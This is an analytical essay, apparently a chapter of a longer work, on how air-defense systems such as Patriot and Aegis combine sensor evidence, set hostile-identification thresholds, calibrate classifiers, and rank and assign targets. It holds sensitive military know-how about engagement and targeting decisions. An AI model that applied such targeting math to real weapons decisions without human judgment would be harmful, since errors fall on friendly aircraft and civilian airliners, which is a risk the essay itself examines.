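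Adding points is a sensible way to combine evidence if the point values are right, but the public manual does not explain how the Army chose them. Newer public sources do not help with the values either. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a manual for all the US services, covers the identification of air threats but has appendices on a classified network.

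### Working out what each reading is worth

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, proposed a way to derive the threshold instead of choosing it by intuition. Ralston worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, and thought that existing procedures were rigid and relied on untested assumptions about how well each sensor performs. The method uses the performance of the sensors, the mix of friends and hostiles in the air, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

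Ralston's example has four sources of evidence: IFF, a visual observer, radar-based type recognition, and a data network that passes on what other units know. For each source, a table gives the probability of every possible reading from a true friend and from a true hostile. Ralston invented all the values, so none describes a real sensor.

| Source and reading | Probability if friend | Probability if hostile | Ratio, hostile to friend | Points |
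|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF: valid reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −7.8 |
| IFF: no reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 | +3.5 |
| Observer: friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −7.0 |
| Observer: hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | +7.0 |
| Observer: cannot tell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Type recognition: friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −6.0 |
| Type recognition: hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | +7.8 |
| Type recognition: cannot tell | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 | +0.4 |
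| Network: friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −11.5 |
| Network: hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | +6.0 |
| Network: no identity | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | +4.8 |

The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is from a hostile than from a friend. A missing IFF reply has a ratio of only 2.25. If 10 percent of the aircraft in the area are hostile, a missing reply alone raises the chance that a given aircraft is hostile from 10 to 20 percent.

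Two possible IFF readings and three from each of the three other sources give 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If the sources are independent, the likelihood ratio of a combination is the product of its four ratios. The most hostile combination is no IFF reply and "hostile" from the other three sources, with a ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270.

The points column, which is not in Ralston's paper, shows how the ratios relate to a scoring system like Patriot's. Each entry is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. The combination with a ratio of 270 scores 24.3. Patriot uses the opposite signs, with positive points indicating a friend. If Patriot's points do not match the ratios for its actual sensors, its totals give some evidence too much weight and some too little.

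A rule specifies, for each of the 54 combinations, whether to declare the track hostile. There are about 10^16 possible rules, and almost all of them are bad. Ralston ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio and adds them to the "hostile" list one at a time from the top. This produces 55 rules, from "never declare hostile" to "always declare hostile." No other rule using the same sensors can catch more hostiles than one of these without also mislabeling more friends. Choosing among the 55 requires the other two inputs.

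### The threshold

Ralston used five labels from a system then under development for Aegis: hostile; unknown, assume enemy; unknown, evaluated; unknown, assume friend; and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. The most important threshold is therefore between "hostile" and "unknown, assume enemy," written *uae*.

Suppose the system currently gives the label *uae* to some combination of readings, *j*. Changing the label to "hostile" adds a cost whenever the aircraft is really a friend. The expected addition is

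p(F) × p(j|F) × [c(h|F) − c(uae|F)]

Here p(F) is the share of friends among the aircraft the system meets, p(j|F) is the probability of those readings from a friend, and c(h|F) is the cost of calling a friend hostile. The change also saves a cost whenever the aircraft is really hostile:

p(H) × p(j|H) × [c(uae|H) − c(h|H)]

The change is worth making if the saving is larger than the addition. Rearranged, that means the likelihood ratio p(j|H)/p(j|F) has to exceed

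T1 = [p(F)/p(H)] × [c(h|F) − c(uae|F)] / [c(uae|H) − c(h|H)]

Sensor performance determines how the combinations rank, but it does not appear in T1. The traffic and the costs determine where to cut the list.

In the main example, 90 percent of aircraft are friends, so p(F)/p(H) is 9. Ralston's costs make the second fraction 9 as well, so T1 is 81. The second fraction would be 9 with costs of 1 for calling a friend hostile, 0.1 for either *uae* label and 0 for calling a hostile aircraft hostile.

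Only two combinations pass, with ratios of 270 and 202.5. Together they catch 12.8 percent of hostiles and mislabel 0.06 percent of friends. In both, the aircraft has not answered IFF, the observer reports a hostile, and type recognition reports a hostile. The network reports a hostile in one and has no identity in the other. In words, the rule is:

*Declare an aircraft hostile only if it does not answer IFF, an observer and type recognition both indicate hostile, and the network does not list it as a friend.*

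An officer could follow that rule without knowing the mathematics. It is so strict that 64.7 percent of hostiles end up as "unknown, assume enemy," along with 4.4 percent of friends. The next combination on the list has a ratio of 54, and an aircraft that produces it has an 86 percent chance of being hostile, which is still not enough.

This is because a likelihood ratio of exactly T1 always makes the odds that the aircraft is hostile equal to the cost fraction, here 9 to 1, or a 90 percent probability. That probability is the closest the method comes to a numerical meaning for "reasonable certainty." It depends only on the costs, and the traffic determines how much evidence is needed to reach it.

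### The same sensors in different traffic

Ralston also considers a sky in which 99 percent of aircraft are friends, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. T1 then rises to 891, which no combination of the four sources can reach, so the rule with the lowest expected loss is never to declare anything hostile. This becomes the best rule once friends exceed about 96.8 percent of aircraft, the point at which T1 equals 270. If friends and hostiles are equally common, T1 falls to 9. The 96.8 percent figure and the even-odds results below are calculated here from Ralston's tables.

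| Friends among aircraft met | T1 | Combinations labeled hostile | Hostiles labeled hostile | Friends labeled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 11 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 891 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Two of the eleven combinations that pass at even odds include a valid IFF reply. In both, the observer and type recognition report a hostile and the network does not list a friend. The arithmetic is right, given that 10 percent of hostiles in the example manage a valid reply. Many commanders would still want a valid reply to always prevent a hostile label, as it does in Patriot unless an operator revokes it. With these numbers, that veto would let only about 1.4 percent more of the hostiles escape the label and would spare about 0.09 percent of the friends.

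In Ralston's own even-odds case, the cost of labeling a hostile "friend" also rises, to equal the cost of labeling a friend "hostile." Ralston describes this as the more significant of the two changes. It doesn't affect which tracks become hostile, because that cost does not appear in T1, but it does raise the evidence needed to label a track "friend." A commander who responds to a dangerous enemy by raising only that cost would get more unknown tracks but the same number of hostile ones.

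Rules written in words tend to omit the proportion of aircraft that are friendly. Ralston's example allows engagement if either the observer or type recognition indicates hostile and neither IFF nor the network indicates friend. By the same tables, it would catch about 56 percent of hostiles and mislabel 1.7 percent of friends. If friends and enemies are equally common, this is almost as good as the best rule. But if 900 of 1,000 aircraft are friends, it would label about 56 enemies and 16 friends hostile, while the two-combination rule would label 13 enemies and an average of 0.5 friends hostile. The weakest combination that the verbal rule accepts has a likelihood ratio of 8.1, so when 90 percent of aircraft are friends, an aircraft that produces it is more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

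A numerical limit on the error rate has the same weakness. Ralston discusses a requirement that the system mislabel fewer than 1 percent of friends. With the four sources, such a rule could accept the top seven combinations and catch 49 percent of hostiles. But if 99 percent of the traffic is friendly, about two-thirds of the aircraft it labels hostile will be friends. This requirement is easy to confuse with a limit of one mistake per hundred hostile labels, for which an engineer would set a very different threshold.

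These differences matter most when the enemy's air force hardly flies, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Settings chosen for contested airspace become more dangerous to friendly aircraft as the campaign succeeds, even if operators don't change them.

Patriot's peacetime and wartime point sets may address this. In Ralston's terms, though, a change in the traffic or in the consequences of errors should move the threshold. The points should change only if friends or hostiles behave differently, for example if friendly pilots follow corridors more carefully in wartime. A separate set of points could have the same effect as a moved threshold, but someone comparing the sets could not tell whether a difference reflected a change in behavior, traffic or the consequences of errors.

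### Where the rules of engagement enter

ROE affect the calculation mainly through the cost figures. Ralston leaves these figures to commanders and expects the values to remain partly subjective. A commander would have to consider what an enemy aircraft is likely to be carrying, how vulnerable its target is, whether another defense could still stop it, and how much military and political harm shooting down a friend would do. Intelligence staffs would supply the expected mix of friends and hostiles.

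Few commanders could say offhand that one error is nine times as bad as another, so it may be easier to infer the ratio from a rule they already use. With 90 percent friends in the air, the sample verbal rule makes sense only if calling a friend hostile is slightly less bad than leaving a hostile at "assume enemy." An officer who found that unacceptable would know that the rule was too loose for the traffic. However, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that overly restrictive ROE can lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

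The harm from a wrong label also depends on how units treat the track afterward, which can change with weapons control status. Under weapons free, the label "unknown, assume enemy" no longer protects an aircraft from being fired on. By Ralston's figures for a case where 90 percent of aircraft are friends, units that spared only tracks labeled "friend" could fire at 91 percent of hostiles and 11.7 percent of friends. If they also spared tracks labeled "assume friend," as Patriot does, the shares would be 84 and 6.8 percent. An order to go from tight to free would thus expose at least a hundred times as many friends to fire, even with the same identification thresholds.

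Ralston counts neutrals as friends, so a single column has to describe both allied fighters and foreign airliners. An airliner cannot answer an encrypted military query, so "no reply" is certain and its ratio is 0.9 instead of 2.25, which makes it very slight evidence that the aircraft is harmless. Averaging the two groups into one column understates the risk to airliners.

Finally, the method identifies whose aircraft it is, while the US rules also permit force because of what an aircraft does. In a larger example, Ralston treats "hostile action" as one more sensor. It detects such action in 40 percent of hostiles and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of friends, so a report is 8 times as likely for a hostile as for a friend. If 99 percent of aircraft are friends, an aircraft reported to be attacking would have only a 7 or 8 percent chance of being hostile, before any other evidence. This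 is reasonable if the report comes from a poor sensor, but a coded rule's exception for self-defense has to work separately from this score.

### Sources that repeat one another

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources are independent for a given kind of aircraft. Ralston makes this assumption to keep the example simple and lists partial correlation as a subject for further research. The assumption is most likely to fail for the data network, because its reports may come from someone else's visual sighting or an earlier IFF query.

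Suppose the network's "hostile" just repeats what the observer has already reported. The strongest combination then contains three pieces of evidence instead of four, and its true ratio is 2.25 × 5 × 6 = 67.5, which is below the threshold of 81. The system would still calculate 270 and label the aircraft hostile. The operator would see four sources in agreement, which would make the mistake harder to notice.

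New sources are valuable if they are independent. Ralston adds compliance with airspace procedures, point of origin and hostile action to the original four sources. None of them is very accurate, but with rules that catch half of the hostiles, the additions cut the share of friends mislabeled from about 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

### Performance that nobody has measured

Ralston expected the sensor tables to be the hardest part to obtain. Sensor performance changes with range, altitude and the aircraft's angle to the sensor, and no test program is likely to cover every condition. Ralston suggested that a panel of experts could supply figures in the meantime.

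A modest error in those figures can lead the system to label tracks hostile on too little evidence. The example assumes that type recognition wrongly reports "hostile" for 5 percent of friends. If the real figure is 15 percent, the ratio for that reading is 2 instead of 6. The second of the two passing combinations then has a true ratio of 67.5 and should not pass. The system would still accept both combinations, and it would mislabel three times as many friends as its designers expected.

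Testing the final rule directly would be difficult too. It is expected to mislabel 6 friends in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the real rate is no higher, testers would need about 5,000 friendly flights in realistic conditions without an error. In practice, they would probably have to measure each sensor separately and multiply the results, which again assumes that the sensors are independent.

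### A learned classifier as one more source

Engineers can now build type recognition by training a neural network on labeled examples. The network typically outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each possible class, and a cutoff turns the score into a label. Ralston's framework can treat the classifier as another table, with rows for bands of scores such as "above 0.95," "0.5 to 0.95" and "below 0.5." Testers measure how often friends and hostiles fall into each band.

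The score is not a likelihood ratio, however. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes a system for detecting drones by sound, explains that statistical theory supports a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but that the system instead uses one on the model's estimate of the probability that a drone is present. That estimate already reflects how common drones were in the training data.

A score's meaning is also easy to misread. In *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a design for combining several kinds of drone sensor, three detectors listened to background noise and each correctly concluded that there was no drone. Their "confidence" values measured confidence in the label they had given, so a high value meant that a drone was probably absent. The fusion formula treated these values as evidence that a drone was present and produced a threat score of 0.68. The developers found the defect and added a separate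 value for the probability that a drone was present.

A cutoff of 0.95 has a clear meaning only if the classifier is calibrated. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the usual definition: about 60 percent of the predictions a model makes with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct. Engineers can adjust a model's scores after training to achieve this, but *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that the usual adjustments depend on the deployment data resembling the data used to make the adjustments.

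### A cutoff in a different mix of traffic

If a classifier is trained and perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, a score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile. Because the training mix was even, the likelihood ratio is also 19. When the proportion of hostile aircraft in the traffic changes, the same score no longer gives the correct odds. The figures below use the cost fraction of 9 from Ralston's example.

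| Friends among aircraft met | Actual chance that an aircraft scored 0.95 is hostile | Score needed to reach T1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.900 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.988 |
| 99% | 16% | 0.9989 |

A score of 0.95 means 95 percent certainty only in the first row, so a staff that approved it as a cutoff on that basis would be wrong in the others. In the last row, five out of six aircraft with that score would be friends. Raising the cutoff to 0.9989 would solve the problem in theory, but the classifier would have to distinguish reliably between scores of 0.998 and 0.999, and testers would need very many examples to check that it could.

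The correction is simple if only the mix has changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets out the algebra for medical tests, which face the same problem when a disease is rarer in the clinic than in the study. The part of the score that comes from the likelihood ratio stays the same, so one can remove the training mix and put in the local one:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of hostile / training odds of hostile)

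A planner who adjusts a classifier's score for the expected mix of friendly and hostile aircraft needs to know the mix in the training data, and can easily count the mix twice without it. Suppose the training data were 90 percent friendly and the classifier gives an aircraft a score of 0.5. That score already reflects the scarcity of hostiles, and corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of hostile. If the planner takes 0.5 to mean "no evidence either way" and then adjusts for a sky with 90 percent friends, they will calculate a 10 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile, instead of the correct 50 percent.

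The correction also depends on good calibration. In a simulation reported in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), estimates of the new mix became less accurate as calibration worsened, though they remained much better than no correction. This kind of correction cannot raise a probability of zero, so if a classifier is wrongly certain that a track is not hostile, intelligence about an approaching raid will not change the result.

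### When the aircraft or the surroundings look different

Reweighting for the mix assumes that friends and hostiles still look the way they did in training, which is often untrue. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, tested a drone detector that uses microphones. They set its cutoff to give false alarms on 1 percent of one-second recordings of background noise from their own equipment, and did not change it afterward. In the main test on their own recordings, the detector caught about 92 percent of the one-second recordings with drones. On other people's recordings, with different microphones and surroundings, it caught between 78 and 83 percent, depending on how they had trained it. On the hardest set, the best version caught 66 percent.

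False alarms stayed about as rare with unfamiliar background sounds, including street traffic. An alarm was therefore nearly as strong evidence of a drone as before, with a likelihood ratio of around 80 or 90 throughout. But the absence of an alarm became weaker evidence that there was no drone. It was about 12 times more probable without a drone than with one in familiar conditions, and only about 5 times more probable in unfamiliar ones. A rule that treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety would have become much less reliable, and checking only for false alarms would not have revealed this.

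Even a 1 percent false alarm rate can be too high, because a system that makes one decision every second would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If a drone were in range for one minute a day, only about 6 percent of the alarms would be real. An operational system would presumably wait for several alarms in a row, but successive seconds of the same noise are not independent, so waiting would reduce false alarms by less than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

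Recognition from radar images can fail much more badly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from the air. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from the two scenes used for training, but 22.8 percent of the time in three new scenes.

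This was partly because the network had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out, a network could still name its type in 75.6 percent of images from the training scenes, but only 6.9 percent from new ones. Hiding the background instead raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 percent, which is still poor. Shaya found the same shortcut in an older, widely used set of ten military vehicles, where a network scored 73.3 percent with the vehicle missing. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

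Aircraft in flight have less background behind them than trucks in a field, so the figures do not transfer directly to air defense. The effect of viewing angle is more likely to transfer. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training images came from an angle 15 degrees away from the test images, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees. A single row in a sensor table cannot represent all three accuracies, but the system usually knows the angle and could use a different row for each.

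Adding reference data on some vehicle types can make the others harder to identify. In another of Shaya's tests, most types had training images from the test angle and a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network correctly identified the types without such images only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when every type lacked them. It mistook most of their images for types that did have training images from that angle. An air force with excellent radar data on the enemy's aircraft and little on a new ally's could misidentify the ally's aircraft as hostile for the same reason.

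A classifier's confidence score is a poor way to detect unfamiliar objects, because classifiers tend to give overly high scores to kinds of objects that were not in their training data. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) examines an alternative for radar images of ships, which measures how far a new image lies from the typical example of each known class. A large distance from every class suggests that the object belongs to none of them. An identification system could use this measurement to report "cannot tell" instead of a confident wrong answer.

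Someone would still have to decide how much a "cannot tell" result counts as evidence. In Ralston's tables, the result is nearly neutral when it comes from type recognition, but it counts 3 to 1 toward hostile when it comes from the data network, because the network usually identifies friendly aircraft. For a classifier, the right value depends on whether the aircraft missing from its library belong mostly to the enemy or mostly to allies and neutrals. That value can change when a new country joins the coalition, even if the classifier stays the same.

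## Choosing threat weights and firing priorities

When several aircraft approach at once, someone has to decide which ones the defenders may engage and which they should engage first. The ROE govern the first decision through the identity label and the weapons control status. Threat evaluation guides the second, which the ROE seldom govern. Many designs reduce threat evaluation to one number per track, and that number can end up being used for both decisions.

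### An airliner at the top of the list

The simplest threat score is a weighted sum. The system rates each track from 0 to 1 on several factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

S is the track's threat score, the three s values are its ratings, and the three w values are the weights, which add up to 1. In this invented example, s₁ rates how close the aircraft is to an air base in flying time, s₂ rates its speed, and s₃ is 1 if it has not answered IFF and 0 if it has. Track A is an airliner, one minute from the base, that answers IFF in the unencrypted mode airliners use. Track B is a much faster aircraft, six minutes away, that has not answered.

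| Track | Closeness | Speed | No IFF reply | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (airliner) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

A staff could have a good reason to choose the second set of weights, such as a recent attack that left the crew too little time to respond. But the change ranks the airliner first, even though the ROE and the identification criteria are the same. The airliner scores 0.5 higher on closeness, 0.5 lower on speed and 1 lower on IFF, so it ranks first whenever w₁ is greater than w₂ + 2w₃.

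The scale used for each rating also affects the ranking, just as the weights do. Suppose the closeness rating falls from 1 to 0 over ten minutes, which gives the 0.9 and 0.4 in the table. If an engineer stretches the scale to twenty minutes, the ratings become 0.95 and 0.7. With the second set of weights, the airliner then scores 0.725 and B scores 0.75. This puts B first again, although an officer who approved only the weights would not have approved that ranking.

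Older air defense systems often used a cruder rule that ranked the closest threat first. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026) criticize this rule for ignoring most of what matters in a modern attack. It in effect puts all the weight on closeness, and would also rank the airliner first.

### Why eligibility needs its own gate

With the first set of weights the airliner ranks second, but that protects it only while the defenders have a single missile to assign. Matching several weapons to several targets is the weapon-target assignment problem, which Manne introduced in 1958, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. In the standard form, which appears in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026), the aim is to choose the pairings that minimize

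Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- Vⱼ is the value of target j, meaning how much its destruction is worth to the defenders.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that a shot from launcher i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if launcher i fires at target j, and 0 otherwise.
- Σⱼ adds up the results for all N targets, and Πᵢ multiplies across all M launchers.

The product is the chance that target j survives everything fired at it, if the shots succeed or fail independently. The whole expression is then the expected threat value that survives. The constraint Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every launcher i assigns each launcher exactly one target, so no launcher can hold its fire.

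Suppose a designer uses the threat scores 0.51 and 0.66 as the values, and the battery has two launchers, each with a 70 percent chance of a hit.

| Assignment | Surviving value of A | Surviving value of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at B | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| One at each | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Both at A | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The best solution assigns one missile to the airliner. Allowing a launcher to hold fire would not change this, because shooting at the airliner still lowers the total. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, but then whether the airliner is fired on depends on the price of a missile.

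The remedy is to remove the airliner before the calculation starts, so that the N targets include only tracks the defenders may engage. The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual describes such a filter. The software always assessed hostiles as threats, assessed unknowns only where the status was weapons free, and never assessed friends of any kind. To fire at a friend manually, an operator first had to relabel it as hostile.

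Replacing the gate with a single value for each track would make the standard of identification depend on what the aircraft is approaching. A decision theorist might still prefer the single value because the gate discards information. Ralston's method already weighs the chance that an aircraft is hostile against the harm of a mistake, and the same arithmetic could produce such a value, which would be negative for a known airliner. But suppose shooting down a friend counts as a loss of 1 and losing a certain asset as a loss of 100. A 2 percent chance that an aircraft will destroy the asset would then justify firing, because 0.02 × 100 is more than 0.98 × 1. A planner who raised the asset's value to get it more missiles would also lower the standard of identification around it. A commander might accept a lower standard in an emergency, but should have to order it openly.

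If the system wrongly labels an airliner hostile, the gate does not protect it, and the airliner's closeness to the base then counts fully toward its threat score.

### Turning the asset list into values

The values in the assignment problem normally come from the list of defended assets. Brown (2006), in *Analysis and Design of a Cooperative Weapon Assignment Module*, a thesis on missile defense, gives each asset a value and aims to maximize the total value that survives an attack. If every threat is heading for a different asset, this is equivalent to the earlier problem with

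Vⱼ = Wⱼ × dⱼ

where Wⱼ is the value of the asset that threat j is heading for, and dⱼ is the chance that the threat destroys it if nothing stops it. A missile with a 50 percent chance of destroying an air base worth 10 has a value of 5. One with an 80 percent chance of destroying a fuel depot worth 4 has a value of 3.2.

Brown assumes that the defense knows which asset each threat is heading for. That is reasonable for a ballistic missile on a fixed path, but an aircraft can turn toward another asset. Asset values are also uncertain, partly because they depend on whose view the planners take. *IPB in Support of Air Defense Operations*, guidance for Patriot units, defines high-value targets as assets that either the enemy or the friendly commander considers important to the mission.

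Commanders usually rank their assets, but a rank doesn't show how much more one asset matters than another, so it isn't enough to fill in W. Patriot units gave each asset a priority from 1 to 8. According to the manual, an asset with priority 2 is more important than one with priority 6, but not three times as important, and changing the 6 to a 3 would produce the same threat assessment. In the assignment problem, however, the size of the difference can change the solution. With two missiles, a 70 percent chance of a hit and one threat to each of two assets, the best solution fires both missiles at one threat if it has more than 3.3 times the value of the other, and otherwise fires one at each. An engineer who turned ranks into values would therefore be deciding for the commander whether to leave an asset undefended.

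Patriot avoided the problem by sorting targets instead of adding up scores. Each target took the priority category of the most important asset it threatened, and all targets in a higher category came before those in a lower one. Within a category, the software used the time to last launch, which is the time the target needs to reach the asset minus the time a missile needs to reach the target. If an aircraft is 90 seconds from the asset and the missile needs 40, the crew has 50 seconds left to fire. Targets with less than ten seconds left came first, then the others in order of missile flight time, and finally those already too close to stop in time. The targets below are invented.

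| Place in queue | Priority of threatened asset | Time to last launch | Missile flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 120 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | −5 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 3 seconds | 20 seconds |

The fourth target is the most urgent of those the battery can still stop in time, but it ranks below a target that can wait two minutes and another that it may already be too late to stop. In automatic mode, the system could move down the queue if it could not engage the first target immediately, which would sometimes save the second asset. A weighted sum would let extreme urgency outweigh a small difference in importance. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the commander meant by "priority 1", which cannot be determined from the number alone.

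The asset list could also undercut the right of self-defense. A Patriot battery did not defend itself as an asset unless someone had entered it on the list, so a planner who listed only what the battery was there to protect would leave the crew without a self-defense alert. The manual recommends giving the battery the same priority as the most important asset.

### Weights from experienced officers

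Threat weights can come from people who assess air threats themselves. The US Navy began studying how they do this after two failures in the late 1980s. The frigate Stark failed to recognize an attacker, and the cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner for one. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes a later series of these studies, whose participants had served at sea in air defense roles on Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years.

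The researchers identified 18 cues, and participants typically used 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often participants used it and how early they looked at it. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an air lane and radar emissions.

Putting these weights straight into a weighted sum would be a mistake. They measure attention, and an officer may check a cue early just because it is quick to read. Liebhaber and Feher's model instead starts from a template for a type of aircraft, such as an airliner, with an expected range for each cue and a baseline threat rating. An unexpected reading reduces the aircraft's fit to the template by the cue's weight, and a poor fit makes the model examine more cues.

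A separate set of adjustments changes the threat rating, which runs from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8, so doubling the speed makes the adjustment nine times as large, which a linear speed rating would not reflect. The participants' ratings did not rise with the number of cues they examined, which led the researchers to doubt that officers simply add up evidence.

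The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.708, within the range of variation among the experts. Their p-value of 0.022 implies that the comparison used only about ten data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.14 and 0.93.

Most of the top six cues concern who the aircraft belongs to, and neither speed nor range is among the six. The officers therefore judged threat by identity as well as urgency. If a system has already used origin, IFF and air lanes to classify a track as hostile, a threat score built from the same cues would count that evidence twice and give little weight to how soon the aircraft will arrive.

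Weights based on officers' judgments can also reproduce their errors. The participants did not change templates when the data conflicted with them, and in about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data they offered an explanation that reconciled the data with the template. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes a similar finding from the Navy's earlier research, in which officers kept their first assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information.

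Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which this kind of error could be measured because the right answer was known. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, they asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify 30 simulated vessels in each 12-minute scenario. Participants counted how many of a vessel's seven features were suspicious. Up to two meant the vessel was friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. All features had equal weight, so a switched-off identification transmitter counted as much as military intelligence about the vessel.

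In the three main scenarios, where participants applied the rule from memory, they recognized only 60 to 75 percent of the suspect vessels. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the less threatening class. The team collected these decisions partly to train Cognitive Shadow, software that uses policy capturing to learn a person's decision pattern from examples. A model that accurately learned this group's pattern would also miss suspect vessels. With real officers and real aircraft, the correct classifications needed to detect this bias are often unavailable.

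### Fuzzy rules, pairwise comparisons and networks

Experts may find it easier to write rules than to choose weights. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) uses fuzzy rules, which combine labels such as "close" and "fast" into a threat level. Each label can be partly true. An aircraft might count as 0.7 close and 0.6 fast. If "and" means multiplication, the rule "if close and fast, then high threat" then applies with a strength of 0.42. The system averages the rules' conclusions, weighted by strength, so the threat level changes gradually as the aircraft approaches.

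The difficulty is that covering every combination of inputs separately would take 2,430 rules in the 2019 design, which has three labels for each of five inputs and ten for the sixth. The sixth input, "intent", means the type of mission, such as strike, escort or reconnaissance, rather than hostile intent under the ROE.

*A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) derives weights from a fuzzy system of this kind. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts normally compare factors two at a time, judging how many times more important one is than the other, and their answers are converted into weights. Here the comparisons came from fuzzy rules that the designers based on intuition and expert opinion and then tuned in simulation. The resulting weights are angle of attack 0.3842, range 0.2076, velocity 0.1478, lethality 0.1296, altitude 0.1223 and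 intent 0.0085. The four decimal places come from the arithmetic and don't reflect the precision of the original judgments. Intent has about one forty-fifth of the weight of angle of attack, which would be alarming if the ranking also decided which aircraft the system could engage, but would affect only the order of fire if a proper separate check decided that first.

Bayesian networks replace weights with probabilities. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) cites an application to air defense. Such a network links each cause to its likely effects, so it can represent landing as the cause of both an airliner's descent and its course toward a runway. A weighted sum would count the descent and the course as two separate signs of danger. Experts still have to supply the probabilities, and firing priority depends on the asset and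 the time left as well as the probability of attack.

Evidential networks also let a reading support a group of possibilities, such as "fighter or bomber", without dividing the support between them. The Australian defense research report *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* adapted such a network from air defense to naval warfare but concluded that the software needed further development.

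### How far the weights can move

A planner can check how much a ranking depends on its weights by changing them one at a time. *CAPE* (2026) tested a system for ranking software vulnerabilities this way. It halved each weight and, separately, increased it by half, rescaling the others each time. It then compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across 30 cases, the median tau was at least 0.93 for every weight, but halving either of two weights lowered tau below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases.

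The same test on tracks A and B makes six changes to starting weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Two of these changes, halving the IFF weight and increasing the closeness weight by half, each put the airliner first. Moving just over 0.1 of weight from IFF to closeness also puts it first.

An average measure of stability can hide a swap like this. In a list of ten tracks, swapping either the first two or the last two gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96, but only swapping the first two changes which target the battery shoots at first. A planner therefore needs to check which tracks moved as well as the overall figure.

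The order of the lowest-ranked threats matters most in a large raid. When Patriot's queue was full, the software added a new target only if that target outranked the least threatening one already there. When the battalion had more tracks than its computer could hold, the software began dropping the least threatening. Under that load, the software could drop a low-ranked track even though the ROE allowed the battery to engage it, and a small change in the priorities could determine which track it dropped.

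## Writing the statements that let the system fire

Aegis links a track to a shot through a doctrine statement, a stored if-then rule that sets what the system does with any track that meets its conditions. A hostile label and a high place in the queue are not enough to launch a missile. Because the ship's own officers write these statements, they are the closest thing to a rule of engagement that a crew can enter directly into the system.

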